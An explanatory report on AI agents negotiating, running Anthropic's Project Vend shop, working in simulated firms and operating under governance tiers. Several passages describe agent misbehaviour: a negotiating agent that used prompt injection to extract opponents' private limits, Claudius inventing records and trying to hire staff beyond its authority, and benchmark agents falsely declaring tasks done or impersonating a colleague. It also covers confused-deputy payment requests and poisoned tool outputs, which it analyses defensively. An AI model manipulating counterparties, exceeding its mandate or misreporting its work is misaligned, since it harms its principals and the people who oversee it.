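Suppose a landlord and a tenant negotiate over the rent and the length of the lease. The landlord gets 80 points for a long lease and 20 for a high rent. The tenant gets 80 points for a low rent and 20 for a short lease. A compromise on an issue gives each side half its points for that issue. If they fail to agree, each side gets 15 points.

| Outcome | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
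|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Long lease, low rent | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Long lease, high rent | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No deal | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Value claimed is the points one side gets, and value created is both sides' total. If each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, both get 80. Negotiation researchers call this exchange *logrolling*, and they call negotiations that allow it *integrative*. Compromising on both issues looks fair, but each side then gives up half of what it wants most.

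A landlord who insists on a long lease and a high rent would get 100 points if the tenant accepted, but the tenant does better by walking away, which leaves the landlord with 15. In a negotiation over price alone, which researchers call *distributive*, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, though the two sides can still waste value by failing to agree.

### What warmth and dominance did

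Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score highly on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts independently, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

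The table converts the final-round results into the difference associated with a score 50 points higher. "No clear effect" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chair: value claimed, all negotiations | $3 more | $3 more |
| Chair: value claimed, deals only | No clear effect | $4 more |
| Employment: points earned, all negotiations | 112 more | No clear effect |
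| Employment: points earned, deals only | 33 fewer | 28 more |
| Rental: points earned, all negotiations | 226 more | No clear effect |
| Rental: points earned, deals only | 90 fewer | No clear effect |
| Chair: other side's rating, all negotiations | 0.25 higher | No clear effect |
| Chair: other side's rating, deals only | 0.01 higher | Less than 0.01 lower |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Their terms were no better than other agents', and were slightly worse in the contract negotiations. In ADEPT's simulations, by contrast, agents that conceded slowly had got good prices but reached too few deals.

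Warm agents also created more value in the contract negotiations, but again only by reaching more deals. Most employment deals were worth within about 100 points of 4,290 to the two sides together, while failing to agree was worth 1,000. Value created therefore mainly measured whether the agents agreed, and was a poor measure of their skill at logrolling. An extra 50 points of warmth was associated with 338 more points of value, equivalent to about 10 more deals per 100 negotiations.

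Opponents' ratings have the same limitation. After a deal over the chair, nearly all were close to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. The average for all chair negotiations was 4.96, so ratings after a failure must have averaged about 3.4. Opponents rated warm agents higher mostly because warm agents were more likely to reach a deal.

The benefits of dominance were narrower. Dominant agents tended to claim more value for the chair, but not for the table in the preliminary round. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance also increases the risk of an impasse, and Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports the same of aggressive agents. That risk is much less certain than the effect of warmth, because dominance had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations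 failed more often, but a conversation may also run long because the two sides' demands are far apart. Coldness may have ended negotiations, whether or not the agent was also dominant.

Two entries fit this reading. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions were to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It often reached deals and did well out of them.

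Warmth and dominance together explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in money or points between individual negotiations. They matter more for an agent's average score, because each agent had 392 negotiations per scenario, enough for most of the luck to average out. In the rental negotiations, the 226 points associated with higher warmth were slightly more than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores, which was 208.

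Warmth may not have caused the better results, because participants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have given better advice in other ways. A stronger test would add a warm or a cold passage to otherwise identical prompts. Participants do not seem to have concluded that warmth helped. Those who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant in the second, although warmer agents had done better in the first.

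Vaccaro compares the finding with Axelrod's, that "nice" strategies did best, but the parallel is fairly loose. Axelrod called a program nice if it never betrayed first, and such programs did well because the same players met repeatedly and could reward or punish each other. The MIT agents negotiated each deal as a single encounter, so their warmth could help them keep the other side talking but could not earn them a reputation.

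Jared Curhan, the negotiation researcher who led the project with Vaccaro, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold. A large retailer bargaining with a supplier that depends on it might therefore gain little from a warm agent. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals.

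The choice of model also limits the results. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. Some agents in the preliminary round must have accepted prices that left them worse off than walking away. The two sides to a deal shared about $100 on average, and the standard deviation of value claimed was about $63. It could not have exceeded $50 if every price had left both sides better off. The competition cannot show whether stronger models would walk away from a cold opponent offering good terms.

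### Manipulating the other agent

One of the agents that claimed the most value manipulated its opponents into disclosing private information about the terms they might accept. It used *prompt injection*, an attack in which outside text leads a language model to follow instructions that its principal did not give. The agent then pressed for better terms whenever an offer was worse than what its opponent had disclosed.

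This agent ranked around the 12th percentile in the other side's ratings, which lowered its overall ranking. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploiting people or agents harms the relationship. But the ratings depended mainly on whether there was a deal, so the agent may have scored poorly because it held out too often for the best terms it knew to be available, whether or not its opponents detected the manipulation.

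Most people would recognise and refuse an improper request for their private limits. A language model is more vulnerable because its developers train it to follow instructions, and it receives both its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as text. It can wrongly treat the opponent's messages as instructions to follow. ADEPT's agents did not have this weakness because they exchanged structured offers and had no way to follow an instruction from the other side.

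A company could recover some of that protection by keeping its limit in ordinary software that checks every offer, so that the language model never receives the figure and cannot disclose it. This would make the model's concessions harder to plan, and the model might still disclose other things, such as how urgently the company needs the goods.

Agents can also use tactics that people would find impractical. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to write out its objectives, the importance of each issue and when to walk away before each negotiation. This is standard advice for human negotiators, but few would do it properly hundreds of times. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what appears to be the same agent, which also hid its preparation from the other side. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and received the second-highest ratings from its opponents.

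Courtesy may work on both people and agents because language models learn from human writing, in which people tend to respond well to courtesy. The competition did not test this explanation. Agents also negotiated only with other agents, so a company cannot assume that a winning prompt would do well against a human supplier.

According to Clubic, Vaccaro thinks that negotiating agents could help people who lack the time or money to hire a professional negotiator. She also warns that they could widen inequalities in bargaining power if the wealthy get the best ones first. Manipulation makes this concern more serious, because a weak agent might reveal its user's private information as well as accept a slightly worse price.

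### When the first offer wins

Each MIT agent faced one opponent at a time and could not look for a better offer elsewhere. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agents that first had to find a trading partner. In their simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, assistant agents act for fictional customers, and service agents act for fictional businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

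In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The assistant searches the market's catalogue, asks the restaurants' agents about their menus and parking, and places an order. It does not know beforehand which restaurants can meet the request or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents do not know the customer's budget.

The agents can take five actions: search, send text, send an order proposal, pay and fetch new messages. Because order proposals are sent separately from text, the market labels offers as offers, which A2A does not.

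With ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest benefit the market could produce. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model tested also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so speed helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as quality did.

This is a failure to compare offers, which better haggling would not correct. A customer's agent that takes the first acceptable proposal may miss a better one that arrives later. A Contract Net manager could avoid this by waiting for its deadline before choosing. A marketplace could go further by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. That would remove the reward for speed, but agents might then favour whichever proposal was listed first. Project Deal's random turns also kept agents from gaining an advantage by replying quickly.

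The market was synthetic and the models date from 2025, so the size of the advantage may well differ today. The finding that every model had the bias is more useful to a company choosing an agent, because it suggests that changing supplier would not have avoided the problem.

### When a structured protocol got in the way

In 2026, Harvard Business Review described a simulation of trade between firms, with AI agents representing both sides. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information the firms disclosed, how much authority their agents had, whether agents could see signs of the other side's reputation, and how rigidly the protocol structured their interaction.

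| What the researchers varied | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| More disclosure | Helped consistently: agents were better able to set up viable exchanges |
| More authority for agents | Helped mainly later, when agents had to move from evaluation to commitment |
| Visible reputation | Agents were more likely to engage, propose exploratory meetings and judge an opportunity viable |
| More structured protocol | Exchanges made less progress in the early and middle stages |

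Protocol designers would have expected the opposite of the last result. Smith's and FIPA's agents could not interact without fixed messages. Language models can read ordinary prose, so they gain less from fixed messages, and the restriction may still prevent them from asking an unexpected question or suggesting an unusual arrangement. Firms exploring whether to do business have many such questions.

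The result also depends on treating progress as success. A Contract Net manager states conditions for bidding so that unsuitable nodes do not bid. If a structured protocol ended unpromising discussions early, the simulation would show less progress even though the firms had saved time. To distinguish this from failure, the researchers would need to know whether the exchanges that stopped would have been worth having.

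A supplier that publishes its capacity and delivery times helps buyers find it, but it should still keep its lowest price private. The simulation's result shows whether firms reached viable exchanges, but not how they divided the gains.

The design does not support a general claim that structured protocols hinder agents. The article's Spanish edition does not name the models or give the number of runs or the size of the effects, so readers cannot judge whether the result would hold with other models or a better protocol. The researchers also conclude that governance designed for people does not transfer directly to agents, but testing that would require people to trade under the same conditions, and the article describes no such comparison. The accompanying survey measured the confidence of 55 executives, 45 per cent of whom agreed that their company was ready for agents to generate or accept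 sales leads, so it has no bearing on protocols.

The result is still a reason not to impose a rigid sequence of messages on firms' first contacts. It is a weaker reason to loosen the rules at the point of commitment, because the reported harm came in the early and middle stages. Project Deal's separate confirmation step, for example, is a rule that applies only at commitment.

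## Project Vend and a simulated company: language-model agents as staff

The MIT agents usually finished a negotiation within about 20 messages. An agent that works as staff has to keep going for weeks, remember what it has agreed and deal with customers who learn how to exploit it. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude in such a job, with help from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

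### The shop's first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent the staff called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, read customers' messages on Slack and consult its own notes on cash and stock. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. It could decide what to stock, reply to customers, change prices at the checkout, order goods by email and pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock or inspect the shelves. The email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

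Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests quickly and refused orders for sensitive items. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. The worst loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes. Because it quoted prices without researching them, it sold the cubes for less than they had cost.

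Its other mistakes were smaller but showed the same lack of commercial judgement. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

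At the end of March the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security staff told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the behaviour.

### Better tools and a manager

A December report from Anthropic with the same main title, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claudius gained a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It still needed a person to pay for purchases.

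Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. This made prices higher and waiting times longer, but more realistic, and Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The shop also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved almost 90 per cent of them, close to the 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests that people accept. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal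 transcendence" through the night.

Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, its manager. This is uncertain, because the models, tools and prompts changed during the same months and there was no comparison shop without Cash. Even the fall in discounts may not be due to Cash, since Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for them. But Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so there was little reason to expect it to catch Claudius's mistakes.

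A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Anthropic considers it more successful than Cash, partly because its job was clearly separate from selling food and drink. Many of its products made a decent profit, and it even sold some types of tungsten cube profitably, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

The agents remained easy to mislead. Cash and Claudius were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to do so, and the wage was below California's minimum. An employee also convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius then announced that a man called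 Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Anthropic later let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the shop in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A shop that makes money from friendly colleagues can therefore still fail when customers are determined to exploit it.

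### Andon Labs opens a public shop

By June 2026, the office vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafes, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. One of these is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

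Luna chose the stock and interior design, and interviewed and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell them at the start of the interviews that their boss would be an AI agent. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend, though it persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute. Andon Labs dealt with the lease and helped with permits. It employs both workers, guarantees their pay, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

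The founders did not expect the shop to make much money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an SFGate report from September that found the shop without customers and losing money fast. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, so a competent human manager might also have struggled to make a profit. The missed shift is clearer evidence of poor management by Luna, because scheduling staff is an ordinary management task that does not depend on customer demand.

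### A simulated software company

A shop produces memorable incidents, but nobody can rerun the same month with another agent. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a repeatable test set in a simulated software firm, with 175 tasks in programming, project management, human resources, finance and administration. The agent gets a computer with a web browser and a command line, and access to the firm's code repository, shared files, project planner and chat system. Language models play its colleagues, and some tasks require information that only a particular colleague has.

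Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. In one, the agent must move unfinished work into the next planning period, notify the people responsible, run a test on the code, upload a report and revise it after a manager's comments. Programs check most of the results by inspecting the firm's systems, and a language model judges some written answers. The score for a task is

S = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × F,

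where F is 1 if the agent completed everything and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of five therefore scores 0.3, and one that earns all five scores 1. The formula gives some credit for partial work but keeps a large reward for finishing.

At launch in December 2024, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24 per cent of tasks. It completed 21 of the 69 software tasks but none of the 15 administrative ones, though a clerk would have found many of those easier than the software tasks. Some failures were social. One agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another could not find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

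In a 2025 update to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the best result to about 30 per cent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite the same figure. The figure is a poor guide to agents in late 2026 because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents' abilities have grown rapidly since late 2024. Xu and colleagues did not have human employees do the same tasks, so the results do not show how far the agents fell short of ordinary staff.

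### When several agents do better than one

Companies often respond to a struggling employee by adding a colleague or a supervisor, as Anthropic did with Cash. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, tested whether this works for agents while holding the tools, prompts and total computing budget constant. Their study first appeared in December 2025, and a 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

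- *Independent* agents work in parallel, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents discuss the problem with one another over several rounds.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and also lets its members talk to each other.

The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

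| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised: 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised: 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised: 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid: 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent: 44.4% (−14.9%) |
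| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid: 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent: 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Financial analysis suited teams because its parts hardly depend on each other. One agent could read regulatory news while a second studied company filings and a third assessed operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn ran out of budget before examining any of them in depth.

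Making a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall, and each step depends on the one before. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and only the third agent did necessary work. Messages between the agents used up budget that a single agent would have used on the task. Smith had expected the Contract Net to work best on problems that break into fairly independent subtasks, and these results support that expectation for a very different kind of agent.

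Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held in 15 of 16 further comparisons on software repair and command-line tasks, but the threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent was already well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse. A company should therefore ask first whether the work can be divided, and then whether one agent already does it well.

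The study's statistical model picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations that the researchers had held back, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It was much less accurate at predicting actual success rates on a new kind of task. With only six kinds of task, it is also difficult to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of work that cannot be divided.

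The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also meant that a larger team left each member with less, whereas a firm in a hurry might pay for three agents to finish sooner. The number of turns also rose steeply. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team 27.7, and the researchers' formula predicts about 157 for ten agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a gentler pattern in web development, where the tokens (units of text) used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. That study measured token use, though, and the total kept growing as agents joined.

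Stronger models may make teams less useful. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which teams helped less as their models improved. If the 45 per cent threshold is roughly right, better models will pass it on more tasks. Large divisible jobs are the likely exception, because even an excellent agent can read only one filing at a time.

### One error in a chain of three agents

Without checks, one agent's mistake can carry through the work of the others. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's invoice, a second matches it to an order and a budget, and a third schedules the payment. If the first misreads £1,200 as £12,000, the company pays ten times too much even if the other two do their own steps perfectly, because neither goes back to the invoice.

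Suppose, for illustration, that each agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of jobs, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake it receives. The probability that all three steps are right is 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1 per cent of jobs end with a mistake.

Next, add a coordinator that compares each agent's output with the original documents. It detects 80 per cent of mistakes and has the agent redo the step once, with the same 10 per cent chance of error and no second check. A step is then wrong if the coordinator misses the mistake or the repeated attempt also fails:

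0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.028.

The probability that all three steps are right is 0.972³, or about 0.918, so 8.2 per cent of jobs end wrong. For the misread invoice, the chance of a wrong payment falls from certainty to 28 per cent, with 20 per cent from a missed mistake and 8 per cent from a failed second reading.

| Arrangement | Jobs that end wrong | Average number of steps and checks |
|---|---|---|
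| No check | 27.1% | 3.0 |
| One check at the end; the whole chain repeats if it fails | 11.3% | 4.7 |
| A check after every step | 8.2% | 6.2 |
| A check after every step, by a coordinator that detects only 30% of mistakes | 20.3% | 6.1 |

The single check at the end gives most of the benefit for much less work, though it would come too late if the third agent had already sent the money. The last row resembles Seymour Cash, a coordinator built on the same model as its workers. Such a coordinator may misread an invoice in the same way they do, and the company then pays for twice as much activity with little improvement. The calculation also ignores false alarms, in which the coordinator rejects correct work and the agent may introduce an error while revising it.

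Kim and colleagues measured how errors spread in their teams. Structures with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, which is closer to the result for the weak coordinator in the example than for the strong one. Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the number of wrong answers. On average, single agents failed at 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent teams at 63.0 per cent, only 1.18 times the single-agent rate.

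*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which a similar chain failed. Later agents did not check whether the evidence they received from earlier ones had any substance, and the last agent gave a confident probability. Letting agents criticise each other does not guarantee that they avoid errors either. In another case from the same experiment, one agent dropped a correct minority view under pressure from the rest.

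### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify such failures. Human experts studied 150 traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and agreed on 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement on the labels was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven systems.

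| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

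In one misalignment case, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent had read that the service required a phone number but did not say so, and the login kept failing. Under Jennings's joint commitments, agents in ARCHON had to report such obstacles. In a checking failure, a reviewing agent approved a chess program because it compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess.

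The percentages are shares of the failures found, not the probability that a team will fail. They also do not show how many failures result from working in a team, because a single agent can repeat steps or act against its own reasoning too. Kim and colleagues' comparison with single agents is better evidence on that question.

Later research gives reasons to treat the labels with caution. In *MAESTRO* (2026), two language models judged the same failed run, and one called it an empty answer while the other called it a factual mistake. Human experts also disagreed in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which sorted failed runs by whether agents had established shared facts, asked for what they needed and combined what they knew. The experts' agreement on the first question was only 0.398. The broad finding that teams fail in many ways besides weak reasoning seems reliable, but a difference of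 one or two percentage points between kinds of failure means little.

The share of failures in each category also depends on who owns the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with separate principals and private information. Three of Cemri and colleagues' categories had no counterpart among these agents: repeating steps, losing the conversation's history and restarting the conversation. These three account for about a fifth of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' collection. Other failures arise only when agents have separate principals, or when information or working space is private.

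### Faults of the model, roles, information and incentives

A category such as "not asking for clarification" describes what went wrong without identifying the cause. The agent may have a poor model, an unclear job, or a good reason not to ask. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one thing and run the task again.

| Fault | What to change in a rerun | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use a stronger model and keep everything else the same | Claudius sends customers to a payment account it has invented |
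| Roles | Redefine who does what and who has the final say | Claudius confuses a vote on the manager's name with the election of a manager |
| Information | Give an agent a fact or record it lacked | Claudius prices metal cubes without checking what they cost |
| Incentives | Change what the agent's instructions or training reward | Claudius gives discounts to please customers, although its task is to make a profit |

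Cemri and colleagues ran this kind of test on ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software firm. They rewrote the agents' roles but kept the same model and user requests, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. The gain must have come from the new roles. A company that had blamed the model would have paid for a more expensive one without fixing the cause of the failures.

*MonoScale* (2026) gives a clear example of missing information. A team of ten agents had to answer a question about a picture in a scientific paper. The agent that assigned the work had no information that another agent could read images inside papers, so it kept sending the question to a text search agent. After a trial period in which the assigning agent recorded what each of the others could do, the same ten agents answered the question.

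The categories overlap in practice. Claudius's below-cost prices look like a result of missing information, and in the second phase Anthropic gave it the cost of every item. They were also partly the model's fault, because Claudius could have looked up the costs in the first phase and did not. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures during the same period, so Project Vend cannot show how much each change contributed.

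Claudius had no incentives in the usual sense, since it had no use for money or popularity. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training to be helpful led it to treat customers as a friend would, even though its instructions asked for profit. Adding a manager with the same training did not remove this conflict between helpfulness and profit, and giving either agent more information would not have done so either. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but a limit in the checkout software that rejected any sale below cost would have been firmer, because customers could not have negotiated an exception. Such limits are among the organisational controls that a company sets around its agents.

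Conflicting incentives between companies are not necessarily a malfunction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out that the same act can serve one principal faithfully and fail another. If a supplier's agent withholds the supplier's lowest price, the buyer's team may record a failure to share information, but the supplier would have had more reason to complain if the agent had disclosed it.

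## An Australian framework for agents inside and between organisations

Anthropic could have stopped Claudius from selling below cost by putting a limit in the checkout software, because it and Andon Labs ran the whole shop. A company can't impose such a limit on a supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues built a framework around this difference in a report that Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, prepared for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026. For each risk, they identify who can act on it.

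The framework has three tiers, defined by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- *Singular governance*: one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- *Federated governance*: several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or the operator of a platform may set them.
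- *Open environments*: the agents have no common authority. Any shared rules are standards that some participants have chosen to adopt.

Risks accumulate from one tier to the next. An organisation changes tier by deciding where its agents will operate, regardless of how capable the agents are. A department or team with its own authority can also count as an organisation, so ADEPT's agents were probably closer to federated than to singular governance, even though most of them belonged to British Telecom.

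Reid and colleagues asked a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups how they were using agents in mid-2026. Commercial agents were appearing in most industries, and suppliers were building them into everyday office software, which brought them to non-technical staff. Companies were still exploring which uses were viable. Most of this use seems to have fallen under singular governance. In the two main patterns, staff used agents for work that a person or a program could check, such as coding and research, and companies used narrowly limited agents to read documents or answer customers. The researchers had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

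### Four practices that become harder

Suppose a motor insurer has three agents. A triage agent reads new claims, an assessment agent decides what the insurer owes, and a payment agent sends the money. Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that come under stress when agents interact in this way.

*Attribution* means establishing which agent caused an outcome and who is accountable for it. If the insurer pays a claim it should have refused, the records may be incomplete or too hard to follow to show which step was decisive. Better logs help with both problems. Sometimes, though, several individually reasonable actions combine to cause the loss, and then nobody can trace it to a single agent, however good the logs are.

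*Authorisation* ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. With a single agent, the insurer only has to keep the agent's actions within its permissions. If agents can delegate work or launch other agents, the insurer must also control how much authority they pass on.

*Oversight* depends on people who can follow what the agents are doing and intervene. Adding agents creates more actions to review and spreads the reasoning behind each decision over several records. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills to recognise a bad decision.

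*Evaluation* means checking that the system is fit for its purpose, before and during use. Agents that pass their tests individually can still fail together, so the researchers recommend testing the whole group in a sandbox, starting with few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers then introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable agent, and observe whether the group contains the fault or amplifies it. This testing can be very expensive. The number of possible situations grows steeply with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat runs because the same starting point can lead to different results.

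### One insurer in three tiers

The insurer might first use its agents internally, then connect them to repairers on a shared platform, and finally let them deal with unknown agents on the open internet. The table applies failures and controls from Reid and colleagues to the insurer, with two failures for each tier.

| Tier | Failure | Matching controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One agent leaves out a fact and the next guesses it | Structured forms; a final check against the original claim | The insurer |
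| Singular | The payment agent obeys an agent with no right to order payments | A check of authority at every payment; narrow permissions | The insurer |
| Federated | Insurer and repairer understand "authorised" differently | Agreed definitions; confirmation of terms; a cooling-off period | The platform and its members; the insurer can add an approval step of its own |
| Federated | Repairers' agents settle on high prices | Monitoring of prices across the platform; automatic suspension | The platform, using data that members agree to share |
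| Open | A public tool returns harmful instructions along with its data | Treating the output as untrusted; signed releases; withdrawal of bad tools | The insurer; the tool's publisher; the operator of the tool registry |
| Open | One party vouches for itself under many names | Limits on dealings with strangers; identities tied to a verified principal | The insurer can set limits; nobody yet provides the identities |

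Suppose the insurer's triage agent summarises a claim in ordinary prose and omits the date of the accident. The assessment agent assumes it happened on the day of the claim, which is usually about right. But this accident happened a week before the policy began, so the insurer pays for damage it never covered. A form with fields for the claim number, policy number, accident date, amount and documents would have shown that the date was missing, and the assessment agent could have stopped to request it. The form would not have revealed a wrong date, so the insurer also needs to compare the final decision with the customer's original documents.

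In the payment failure, the triage agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it sends the payment agent a request to pay a customer $2,000. The payment agent treats the message as a legitimate instruction from another agent. Computer scientists call the payment agent a *confused deputy* because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. Language models are especially prone to this error because they tend to follow whatever instructions they receive. The insurer can prevent it by having the payment software check for a recorded approval before each payment.

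Agents on the shared platform can fill in a structured form correctly and still interpret its terms differently. The insurer's agent marks a repair as "authorised", meaning the repairer may inspect the car and quote. The repairer's agent treats this as permission to start work and orders the parts. The insurer cannot impose its definition on the repairer, so the platform's members have to agree on one. They can also require both agents to restate the terms before committing, and allow a period in which either principal can cancel.

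Pricing is harder to police because the repairers' agents may settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Each agent may learn that competitors match its price cuts and follow its increases. Reid and colleagues cite an earlier case, in which Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations facing one or two rivals rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, which did not use language models. The repairers benefit from high prices and have little reason to report them, while the insurer sees only the quotes it receives. The platform can compare prices across all its members, but similar increases may reflect more expensive parts, so an automatic suspension will sometimes punish honest repairers.

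On the open internet, the assessment agent might use a tool on a public server to look up the price of a bumper. Someone who takes over that server can add instructions to the prices it returns, which puts every agent that uses the tool at risk, even if the agents' owners have never dealt with one another. The insurer can remove anything that resembles an instruction from the tool's output. It can also require tools whose publishers cryptographically sign each release, though a signature shows only where a tool came from, not that it is harmless.

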